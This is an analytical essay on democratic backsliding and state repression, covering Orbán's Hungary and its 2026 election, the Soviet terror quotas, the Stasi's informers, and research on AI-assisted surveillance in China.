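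The European Union could have penalised Hungary heavily. In 2018 the European Parliament began a procedure that can end in the suspension of a member state's voting rights, but every other government must agree, and some sympathised with Orbán. The EU also withheld funds from Hungary, about $32 billion at the peak. In December 2023 it released about $12 billion, officially because of judicial reforms, though CIVICUS Lens thinks the timing suggests the EU traded the money for Hungary's vote on funding for Ukraine.

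Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025, the largest fall among the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as autocratizing. They have classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that its multiparty elections are not free and fair enough. In 2022, six opposition parties ran together and won 35% of the vote, against 53% for Fidesz.

### The defeat of 12 April 2026

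Four years later Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza, a party that had never before contested a parliamentary election. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in the final count, up from a preliminary 138, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Fidesz and its ally won 52, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk won the other six. Turnout was a record 79.6%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026), about ten points higher than in 2022.

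Magyar was a Fidesz insider who broke with the party in February 2024, after Hungary's president pardoned a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse at a state institution. He then released a recording in which his then-wife, who had served as Orbán's justice minister, discussed government interference in a corruption case. Fidesz had beaten earlier challengers by portraying them as agents of foreign liberals, which was hard to do with a conservative who knew the system firsthand.

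Magyar also competed for votes that the opposition had given up on. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes villages where the local mayor controlled public-works jobs, the radio carried government propaganda, and people kept their political views to themselves. Many opponents of Fidesz there didn't know how many of their neighbours agreed with them. Tisza signs in the windows of ordinary houses helped them find out. Officers deciding whether to join a coup face the same problem, and in both cases people's beliefs about one another could change faster than their opinions of the government.

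Fidesz won about 2.46 million list votes in the final count, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), down from just over three million in 2022. It lost roughly a fifth of its support even though more people voted. This is more desertion than Ésik suggests in arguing that Orbán kept most of his base and that new voters outnumbered it. The economy was one reason for the losses. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) points out that Orbán campaigned on war and sovereignty while voters worried about inflation, stagnation and falling living standards.

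Some state employees also stopped cooperating. Shortly before the vote, a former police captain, Bence Szabó, told the investigative news site Direkt36 that the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza. He said it had also used a police unit meant for child-pornography cases to investigate two of the party's computer specialists.

The electoral system gave Tisza a much larger share of seats than of votes. Tisza won 55% of the constituency vote but 96 of the 106 constituencies, and its national list added 45 seats for a total of 141, according to D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026). Had all 199 seats been shared in proportion to list votes among the three parties that entered parliament, Tisza would have had about 109, enough to govern but well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority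 in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, reports that about 60 other laws on state institutions require the same majority. Orbán's rules favored the largest party, so they protected him only while he led it, and once Tisza overtook his party they gave it the power to undo his work.

One reading of this result is that the essential checks had survived. Opposition candidates could stand, independent pollsters and journalists could still work, officials counted the votes honestly, and Orbán conceded the same evening. CIVICUS Lens says his prompt concession confirmed that Hungary had not become a hardened autocracy like Belarus or Russia.

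On the other reading, most of the checks had gone, and the opposition was strong enough to win without them. The courts, prosecutors, public media and EU did not stop Orbán. Removing him took a credible defector, an economic slump and the highest turnout since the end of communism. A weaker challenger would probably have lost, as the opposition coalition did in 2022.

The readings are compatible, because an honest count is a different check from an independent court. The second better explains why Orbán lasted sixteen years, and the first explains why he left when he lost. The strength of the surviving check remains uncertain, because Orbán trailed by more than 900,000 votes and had little to gain from disputing the result. A defeat by 20,000 votes would have been a much better test of whether the election office, the courts and the police would stand by the count.

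### The tactics of 44 governments

Many of Orbán's methods are common. Nord and colleagues compared each of the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025 with the same country at the start of its decline. They counted an indicator as worse if it had fallen by more than the margin of error and by at least half a point, usually on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What became worse | Countries, out of 44 |
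|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society organizations | 30 |
| Academic and cultural freedom | 28 |
| Independence of the election authority | 25 |
| Government intimidation at elections | 21 |
| Overall fairness of elections | 20 |
| Parliament's ability to investigate the government | 20 |

Repression of civil society is spreading quickly. A year earlier, it had worsened in 22 of 45 autocratizing countries. Attacks on the media and civil society also tend to come early, according to the V-Dem Institute brief. This order makes sense for a leader who expects resistance, because journalists and campaign groups would explain the purpose of a bill on judicial appointments that the public might otherwise ignore.

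The table covers more than elected leaders. The 44 countries include Burkina Faso, Niger and Myanmar, where soldiers took power, and 16 of the 44 were already autocracies when their current decline began. Peru is also an exception, because its decline has come from a domineering congress. The country has had seven presidents since 2021, only one of them directly elected to the post.

El Salvador closely resembles Hungary. Its congress, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, replaced the judges of the Supreme Court. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 the congress abolished presidential term limits. Twenty-eight countries on the list, now including the United States, began as democracies. Nord and colleagues find that 15 of them are no longer democracies.

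AI played no part in Germany and very little in Hungary. Orbán removed the limits on his power through parliamentary votes, appointments, public contracts and newspaper purchases, and had done most of this by 2018. The Pegasus spyware does not need AI to break into a phone. Fidesz and its supporters circulated AI-generated videos attacking Magyar during the 2026 campaign, but he still won. V-Dem's indicators show that censorship has increased but do not distinguish between censorship by clerks and by software. However, the number of autocratizing countries had already peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, so language models cannot explain the rise.

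### How often countries recover

Democracies that start to become more autocratic usually stop being democracies. The V-Dem Institute brief reports that democracy broke down in roughly 80% of such episodes since 1900, and in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 whose outcome is known. *How democracies prevail* (2021) finds that most democracies avoid such episodes altogether, but that democracies have become substantially less resilient since the Cold War.

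Democratic breakdown is often temporary. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a turnaround as a period of autocratization followed closely by one of democratization. According to the V-Dem Institute brief, about half of the democracies that broke down recovered this way. Those that did usually began to recover within about five years of the start of the decline. Independent courts, honest election authorities, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest recur in these cases.

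With the possible exception of Bolivia, the brief found no democracy that had broken down and then returned to its previous level after more than ten years of autocratization. The earlier calculation of how many years a country spends under usurpers assumed a constant yearly chance of recovery, but these figures suggest that the chance falls over time. Part of this fall may occur because weak rulers lose power early, leaving only strong ones by year eleven. Hungary is now a test of this ten-year pattern. Its voters removed Orbán after sixteen years, but an election is only the start of a recovery, and Hungary's starts from a very low score.

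Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, doubt that most apparent democratic recoveries are real. They found that nearly 90% of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to keep their regained level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, most recoveries had lasted that long. The two recent successes, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

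Limits on power can be hard to restore after a government loses an election because its allies may still hold office. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023, but its ally Andrzej Duda was still president and could veto laws, and its appointees still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal. Donald Tusk's new government could wait for their terms to end, which would stall its reforms, or push them out in ways that might break the law. New leaders may also come to like the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, has since restricted opposition parties himself.

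With 141 seats, Magyar can change the constitution, which Tusk could not do. After the election he told the president, the chief prosecutor and the Fidesz-linked members of the Constitutional Court to resign or face removal. With the same majority, he can also act without being blocked by any opposition party, as Orbán could in 2010.

### Do expert ratings exaggerate the decline?

Most of these counts rest on V-Dem's expert ratings, which some political scientists think make the global decline look worse than it is. The central critics are Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to commentaries on their earlier article. That article used facts that require little judgment instead of the ratings. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Winners' shares of votes and seats have shrunk slightly, and leaders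 evade term limits no more often than before. Governments jail more journalists than in the early 2000s, but fewer journalists die for their work.

Little and Meng accept that countries such as Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic, but they question whether democracy is declining worldwide. Experts who constantly read about the death of democracy may rate their own countries more harshly than they would have rated the same conduct twenty years ago. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* supports this criticism and argues that disappointed observers mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a decline.

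In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers defend the use of expert scores. They argue that objective measures miss what modern leaders do. A government that controls the television stations doesn't need to stuff ballot boxes, so a measure of ballot stuffing will show nothing wrong. They also checked whether the experts had become more pessimistic. Experts can revise their old scores each year, but fewer than 1.4% had changed any since 2019, with no general shift towards harsher scores. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly worsened in 32 countries and improved in 11, while more than 100 showed no significant change. General pessimism would probably have lowered scores in more countries.

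This evidence is useful but incomplete, because an expert could leave old scores unchanged and still judge new events more strictly. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, their statistical model would probably not correct for it.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the suspicion more directly, in an experiment with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. A random half had to think about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. Their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other experts, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

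The prompt did make the experts significantly gloomier about trends in local restaurant quality, which they rated 0.63 on average with the prompt and 0.71 without it. The researchers conclude that experts can keep a global mood out of judgments in their own field. But an extra survey question encourages far less pessimism than ten years of bad news, so the experiment cannot rule out a slow change in the experts' standards.

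Other studies reach conclusions between these two positions. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used easily observed facts to predict what the expert-based scores should be. It found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices show. Three of its four authors also work on V-Dem, so it is harder to dismiss as an attack by outsiders. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), updated in April 2026, reports that the leading measures agree on the direction of change but differ on its size. On V-Dem's electoral index, the average country fell from 0.53 in 2012 to 0.48 in 2025. Weighted by population, the average fell from 0.49 to 0.38.

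The disagreement is partly about what a measure of democracy should detect. Hungary held four multiparty elections on schedule between 2010 and 2022, and Fidesz won them all, as a popular government might have done without bending any rules. Measures based on such facts would barely have registered the capture of the courts and the press. In 2026 the same measures recorded that the incumbent lost and left office, although his appointees still ran the courts and the prosecution service. Ruling parties lose elections at a steady rate, which is good evidence that voters can still remove many of the leaders who tilt the rules. Expert ratings are uncertain, but they are better suited to showing how large a majority those voters need.

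## How did states repress whole populations before AI?

A ruler who has escaped the control of courts and parliament still faces citizens who oppose him, and he often doesn't know who they are. Two communist states dealt with this problem differently. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet police shot about 700,000 people, most of whom were no threat to the government. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, killed far fewer and relied on informers to watch the population. The Soviet police worked with card files and typewriters. The Stasi had some computer databases by the 1980s but still kept most of its records on paper.

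### Order 00447

On 2 July 1937 Stalin had the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, tell regional party and police chiefs to register all criminals and kulaks who had come home from the camps or exile. Kulaks were peasants the state classed as rich. The state had driven hundreds of thousands of their families off their land in the early 1930s. The chiefs had five days to report how many people they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison.

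At the end of the month Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the NKVD (the interior ministry, which included the secret police and the camps), turned these proposals into quotas in Order 00447. *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of Ezhov, gives the totals as 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison for eight to ten years, all within four months. The targets included former kulaks, priests, members of banned parties, soldiers who had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war, and common criminals. Each region had its own quotas, mostly in round numbers. The extract published as Ezhov's *Mass Repressions* (1937) sets Belorussia's quotas at 2,000 people to shoot and 10,000 to imprison, and orders the labour camps to shoot 10,000 of their existing prisoners.

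Gregory describes the procedure in another chapter, *The Great Terror*. NKVD offices took names from card files of internal passports, criminal records and former party members. A team of officers then arrested the suspects, routinely tortured them into confessing, and recommended a sentence. The file went to a troika, a tribunal that usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the regional party secretary and a prosecutor. The accused did not attend, had no lawyer and could not appeal. Leningrad's troika sentenced 658 people to death on 9 October 1937. An officer from Tyumen, in Siberia, later testified that on some days he presented 50 to 60 cases to his troika in an hour.

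Ezhov invited the regions to ask for higher quotas and received many requests. The NKVD chief in Omsk, who reportedly protested against the quotas in July, lost his post that month and was under arrest by mid-August. Omsk started with permission to shoot 1,000 people, but by 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 to death. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) describes how the national totals grew.

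| Order 00447 | To be shot | Camp or prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quotas, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| Actual sentences by November 1938 | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

Jansen and Petrov think Stalin probably authorized the increases in the third row, in notes on the requests or in conversation with Ezhov. Gregory and colleagues are less sure who approved them. Whoever did, Stalin stopped the mass arrests and abolished the troikas with a single decree in November 1938, so the police had not escaped his control.

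The NKVD also ran "national operations" against minorities, above all Poles, whom Stalin suspected of ties to hostile neighbours. These operations condemned 247,157 people to death. Officials in Moscow had to confirm these sentences. They sometimes went through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening and still fell months behind, until the Politburo handed the work to regional troikas in September 1938.

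Jansen and Petrov estimate that all the operations together led to about 1.5 million arrests and 700,000 executions, which means roughly one Soviet citizen in 230 was executed. Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017) puts arrests at 1.7 million or more. Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to Order 00447 alone, but that figure is almost certainly the total for all the operations.

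### Why Stalin used quotas

Police with good evidence against particular people don't need a target number. Gregory and colleagues explain the quotas as a response to poor information. In their model, a ruler falls if opponents make up more than a certain share of the population. His police can label people as opponents, but they make mistakes. Let *a* be the true share of opponents, *t* the largest share the ruler can survive, and *s* the proportion of labelled people who really are opponents. If he removes a share *m* of the population, all of them labelled, then opponents make up (*a* − *s* × *m*) / (1 − *m*) of those who remain. Setting this equal to *t* gives the number he has to remove:

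*m* = (*a* − *t*) / (*s* − *t*).

In an invented country of 10 million people, 3% oppose the ruler, who can stay in power if no more than 2% do. If the police classify 99% of people correctly, about 75% of those they label as opponents really are, and the ruler has to remove 136,000 people, including 34,000 innocents. If they classify only 90% correctly, just 22% of those labelled are real opponents, because nearly everyone is innocent and even a modest error rate means the police mislabel many people. The ruler then has to remove 506,000 people, including 396,000 innocents, and he knows that most of his victims are harmless but not which ones. A later version of the argument, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin's *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), makes this its main conclusion.

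In the Soviet Union, Stalin said denunciations were worth having even if only 5% were right, and Ezhov told his regional chiefs that an extra thousand executions would not matter much.

The national operations had no quotas. Gregory and colleagues think this was because passports and employment records listed everyone's nationality, so the police already knew whom to arrest. Some of their own evidence counts against this explanation. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people police arrested in the operation against Germans were German. Nationwide, according to Jansen and Petrov, Germans were little more than a third of those condemned in that operation.

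The model also assumes that the police want what the ruler wants, but many officers had aims of their own. Those who arrested too few people risked arrest themselves. Regional offices competed, and officers in Western Siberia were ecstatic to learn that they ranked second in the country. Some officers chose victims whose apartments they wanted. Torture produced more names, and officers who ignored them could be charged with protecting enemies. The quotas therefore grew because of the officers' fear and greed as well as Stalin's ignorance of who opposed him.

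In this model, better information reduces the number of people a repressive ruler needs to remove, but it also makes repression more attractive to a ruler who might otherwise have risked an election.

### The Stasi's informers and files

At the end of October 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and about 189,000 informers. The country had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so there was one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87, or one of either for every 59. A country of 300 million with the same ratios would have about 1.7 million secret police and 3.5 million informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives lower figures for the 1980s, 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers, probably because it leaves out some types of collaborator.

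The NKVD of the late 1930s had some 500,000 informants, about one for every 320 Soviet citizens. The Stasi had nearly four times as many informants per head and killed far fewer people, which fits the model that states kill more when they have poor information. But East Germany was also at peace and depended on West German loans, and West German television reported on it, so the comparison only weakly supports the model.

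Most Stasi informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on colleagues, friends and neighbours. Officers chose whom to approach and generally turned away volunteers, which helped screen out people with a grudge. According to Lichter and colleagues, some informers believed in socialism, others wanted benefits such as career help, and only a few were forced to inform. Officers had recruitment targets, so they also signed up people who had little to report.

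A Stasi officer met each informer regularly, often in a borrowed flat, and wrote up their reports. The Stasi kept people's real names in one card index and the code names of informers and cases in another. Only a registration number linked the two, so a clerk who saw a single card could not tell who was informing. If the reports on someone looked serious, the officer opened a case, and colleagues might then read the person's post, tap their telephone or search their home. The files eventually filled about 111 kilometres of shelves.

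By the 1970s, East Germany's leadership wanted diplomatic recognition and preferred quieter methods to arrest. In a directive of January 1976, the Stasi told its officers how to break up opposition groups by ruining reputations, arranging failures at work and sowing distrust between friends. Universities turned away students on the Stasi's advice, and employers blocked promotions, sometimes for the suspect's relatives too. After reunification, the dissident Vera Wollenberger read her file and discovered that her husband had been one of the informers reporting on her.

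### Trust and incomes after the Stasi

The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already discontented, so comparing places with many and few informers cannot by itself show how informers affected people. Lichter and colleagues instead compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. Each district's Stasi office decided how heavily to recruit, while the central government made nearly all other policy, so these counties should have been alike in most ways except the number of informers.

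The economists also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, so that a county's own peculiarities would not affect the result. They followed East Germans who had taken part in a national household survey since 1990, and assigned each to the county where they had lived in 1989. The average county had about 38 operational informers (those who did the spying) per 10,000 people. The table shows the effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people, which is one standard deviation.

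| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Reciprocal behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of those in work | €84 lower |

The loss of income is about what other research would predict from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, so the effect had lasted well over a decade after the Stasi closed. The study is Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch's *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (*Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2021).

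Within the border pairs, counties with more informers in the 1980s had not differed systematically from their neighbours in unemployment, voter turnout or religion in the 1920s and 1930s, which supports the design. However, informer density differed only slightly more between neighbouring counties in different districts (about 15 informers per 10,000 people) than between neighbours in the same district (12). A zealous district chief may also have ordered more arrests, so the results capture the effect of the Stasi as a whole rather than of informers alone.

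The measured losses of income came after 1990, when East Germany's rulers were no longer in power, so the losses would not have deterred them. Distrust between neighbours even suited them while they ruled, because people who suspect each other find it harder to organize.

### Leipzig on 9 October 1989

The Soviet and East German police states both needed a vast staff and depended on informants who had their own interests. They also needed armed men who would use force on command. Soviet officers did so throughout the terror, and organized resistance was largely confined to the North Caucasus. In East Germany, Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in June 1953, but in 1989 the government had to rely on its own forces.

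Protesters had been gathering in Leipzig since early September, after Monday evening prayers at St Nicholas Church. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, even though the authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen to break up the march. A militia commander had promised in the local newspaper to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. China's army had killed hundreds of protesters, or possibly more, in Beijing four months earlier, and East Germany's leaders had publicly approved.

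The Stasi had informers in the church groups and knew when and where the protesters would meet, but knowing this was not enough to disperse a crowd almost nine times the size of the force sent to stop it. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party leader in the district, called Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask what to do. Krenz said he would call back. At about half past six, with the marchers nearing the main station and no answer from Berlin, Hackenberg and the local police chief told their men to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called back later and approved the decision.

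There were several reasons for restraint, and it is hard to say which was decisive. The crowd was peaceful and far larger than the police had planned for. Some militiamen had refused to turn out, so the commanders could not be sure the rest would obey. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The conductor Kurt Masur and five others, three of them local party secretaries, had issued an appeal for calm that was broadcast over loudspeakers across the city, so the police knew the local party was divided. Without a clear order from Berlin, Hackenberg would have been blamed for a massacre. Krenz later took credit for preventing bloodshed, but his call came too late to have done so.

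A large crowd cannot by itself prevent a crackdown. In Beijing, the leadership gave a clear order, brought in troops from other provinces after the first attempt to clear the streets stalled, and dismissed a general who refused to take part. Leipzig's commanders had no such order, and when they held back, people elsewhere learned that they could probably march without being shot. About 120,000 people marched in Leipzig a week later. The party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In December, protesters began to occupy Stasi offices, where officers were already destroying the files.

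### What predicts repression across countries

Two cases cannot show what makes governments repressive in general, so researchers have compared many countries, usually by scoring each one from the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The scores mostly cover killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment.

An influential 1994 study by the political scientists Steven Poe and Neal Tate covered 153 countries between 1980 and 1987. It found much more repression in countries at civil or international war, and much less in democracies. Large populations and poverty had smaller effects. Christian Davenport has found that governments almost always respond to protest or rebellion with some repression. In 2004 he and David Armstrong reported that moving from a harsh autocracy to a milder one made little difference to repression, which fell only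 once a country was close to fully democratic.

Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, criticized most of this research for choosing explanations by their statistical significance. With thousands of observations, a factor can be statistically significant and still barely help predict which governments will torture. Hill and Jones instead measured how well each factor predicts cases not used to fit the model. They used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. If scrambling a factor's values makes the forest's predictions much worse, the factor is useful for prediction.

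Few of the usual explanations passed this test, but civil war and features of the legal system, such as independent courts, did. Democracy predicted political imprisonment much better than it predicted killing or torture. Hill and Jones suspect this is partly because jailing opposition politicians itself lowers a country's democracy score. They explain the study for general readers in *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice* (2014).

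The link between conflict and repression is the most robust of these findings, but it runs in both directions, since repression can also start a rebellion. The link between democracy and repression is also well established, but *Democracy and State Repression*, a dissertation, argues that researchers have never properly tested the theories meant to explain it. Independent courts predict restraint well, but they may not cause it, because a government that intends to torture people may weaken the courts first.

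These findings make it unlikely that technology is the main reason some governments repress and others don't. In the 1980s, countries with similar technology differed enormously in how much they repressed, and wars and institutions predicted a good part of the difference. But the standard models include no measure of surveillance technology, so they cannot show that it has no effect. The scores also capture violence much better than surveillance. East Germany in the 1980s had one of the densest surveillance networks in history but killed few of its citizens. A government that copied it with better technology could score as less repressive than one that tortured a few hundred prisoners.

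## What has AI added to state repression so far?

When the Stasi photographed a crowd, an officer had to recognize the faces. Software can now do much of that work. China has built one of the world's most extensive digital surveillance systems, and leaked documents and two statistical studies make its effects easier to examine than those of most others.

### From data to detention in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in China's north-west. After deadly riots in 2009 and a series of attacks on civilians from 2013, the government began a campaign of mass detention there in late 2016. Up to a million people were held in "political education" camps, according to credible estimates. Police choose whom to investigate partly by using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data on residents and sends alerts about them.

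Most of what outsiders know about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the phone app that connects officials to the platform and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. The investigators never logged in to the central system, so they learned what officials had to enter and which tasks they received, but not everything the system did in between.

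| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers records from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones | Officials visit homes and type in details such as a resident's height and car colour |
| Identification | Compares faces with identity photos and links records to a national ID number | Police take fingerprints, iris scans and DNA from residents aged 12 to 65 |
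| Risk scoring | Applies rules that mark some people as suspicious | Officials decide what counts as suspicious |
| Alert | Sends warnings to checkpoints and tasks to officers' phones | Supervisors assign tasks and check that officers complete them |
| Action | Stores the officers' reports | Police question and detain people, and guards hold them in camps |

If a woman drives through a checkpoint in her brother's car, the platform links the car to her brother's ID number and her face or ID card to her own. Its rules call for an investigation when the driver is not the registered owner, so it sends a task to a local officer's phone. The officer visits her, asks why she had the car, and may search her phone for any of 51 "suspicious" network tools, which include WhatsApp. He then files a report. The platform also triggers investigations of people who use more electricity than normal or leave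 their registered area without police permission.

It is unclear how much of this is AI. An expert on classified Chinese documents told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules like the one about the car. Both may be partly right, because recognizing a face in a video requires machine learning, while comparing a driver's name with the car owner's does not. What the central system does with the pooled data remains unknown.

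A leaked police bulletin from June 2017 records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four parts of southern Xinjiang in about a week. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, after some checking, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, criminally detained 706, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as impossible to detain for the time being. Some of those flagged could not be found, and others had died while someone else kept using their ID card. The four groups add up to 23,993, so officials can have cleared at most 419 people, or under 2%. China's government called the leaked documents fabricated, but the expert ICIJ consulted judged them authentic.

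In the model of Stalin's quotas, a ruler with better information needs to remove fewer innocent people. Xinjiang's police had far more data than the NKVD, but data such as a household's electricity use reveals little about its politics. The police also had orders to detain anyone who "ought to be taken", and in some southern villages they were reportedly told to round up nearly 40% of adults. Under such orders, a long list of suspects mainly helps officers find enough people to detain.

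The campaign also required a large staff. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres (employees of government agencies and state companies) to visit and watch residents at home. That is one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, not counting the police, though the cadres may not all have served at once. The Stasi's network of employees and informers was only slightly denser. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's political control in general depends less on face recognition and location tracking than on the Communist Party's human networks.

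### Face recognition and unrest, 2013 to 2020

Xinjiang is an extreme case, and nobody can separate the effects of the cameras, cadres and camps there because they arrived together. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of face recognition across China. They combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 local episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a global database compiled from news reports. The contracts included 28,023 between public security agencies and companies that make face-recognition software.

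The economists first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of face recognition for the police rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it. The economists also repeated the estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The increase in purchases was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Because weather does not depend on police budgets, a link found this way is more likely to be causal.

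It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduces unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it, and a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture that already had one standard deviation more face recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. If it would normally add eight incidents (an invented number), it would add about six there.

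Several findings support this reading. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce unrest either, but in prefectures with large stocks of both cameras and face recognition, the weather's effect on unrest fell by at least half. Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

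The evidence is still only moderately strong. The main result is statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis and only at the looser 10% level in the other two. The weather varies at random, but police forces choose how much face recognition to buy, and those that buy a lot may also be stricter in ways the data don't measure. Only about a quarter of the recorded incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think China owes its stability primarily to AI, at least not yet.

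### More arrests and fewer public services

Surveillance may also lead a ruler to spend less on the public. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, distinguishes radicals, who organize protests, from moderates, who join them. A dictator who can't tell the two apart has to keep the moderates at home by spending on things everyone uses, such as welfare and roads. If surveillance shows him who the radicals are, he can arrest them and reduce that spending.

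Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police information system that China's central government began funding in 2001. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had just completed it with changes over the same years in counties that had not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between counties and trends common to all of them. After a county completed the system, its security spending and number of political prisoners rose, while its spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell.

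The main concern with this finding is that the government may have first equipped the counties where it already expected trouble, and arrests there might have risen anyway. Xu controlled for earlier levels of repression and matched counties with similar histories, and the results held. But these methods cannot adjust for anything local police knew that is missing from the data.

Xu's study is only indirectly about AI. The Golden Shield began with population databases, ID tracking and internet monitoring, then added street cameras. The police integrated face recognition later. If databases and cameras were enough to shift a government from providing welfare towards arresting people, AI probably strengthens an effect that already existed.

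Together, the two studies suggest that surveillance can reduce unrest without reducing discontent, since people in the counties Xu studied were getting less from their government. Learning about surveillance may add to that discontent. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combined a survey experiment in China with 50 interviews, found that people given revealing information about digital control became significantly less supportive of it, especially when they thought it was aimed at them.

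### Why protest counts do not settle the question

Both Chinese studies rely on data from 2020 or earlier, and the country has seen many protests since. The China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American advocacy group Freedom House, has recorded protests there since June 2022. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 events that year, 44% more than in 2024. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the monitor to argue that the world's most digitally surveilled population has kept protesting, so the technology must be less effective than its reputation suggests.

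A month later, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) reported 846 events in the second quarter of the year, 45% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. Neither this fall nor the earlier rise proves whether surveillance works.

The monitor finds most of its cases on Chinese social media, so its count depends on how many protests occur and how many are visible there. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half, and it thinks censorship explains much of the drop in the monitor's count. Even before that order, two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests had disappeared. According to Tibetan Review, the monitor's research lead, Kevin Slaten, told Sky News that real protests far outnumber those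 it records.

The count of protests can be misleading. Suppose unpaid wages and other grievances would cause 15,000 protests in a year, surveillance prevents a third of them, and the monitor sees half of the rest. It records 5,000. The next year the economy worsens and grievances would cause 22,500 protests. Surveillance again prevents a third and the monitor again sees half of the rest, so it records 7,500. The count has risen by 50% although surveillance works as well as before. If censors then hide half of the protests the monitor would otherwise see, it records 3,750, although just as many protests take place.

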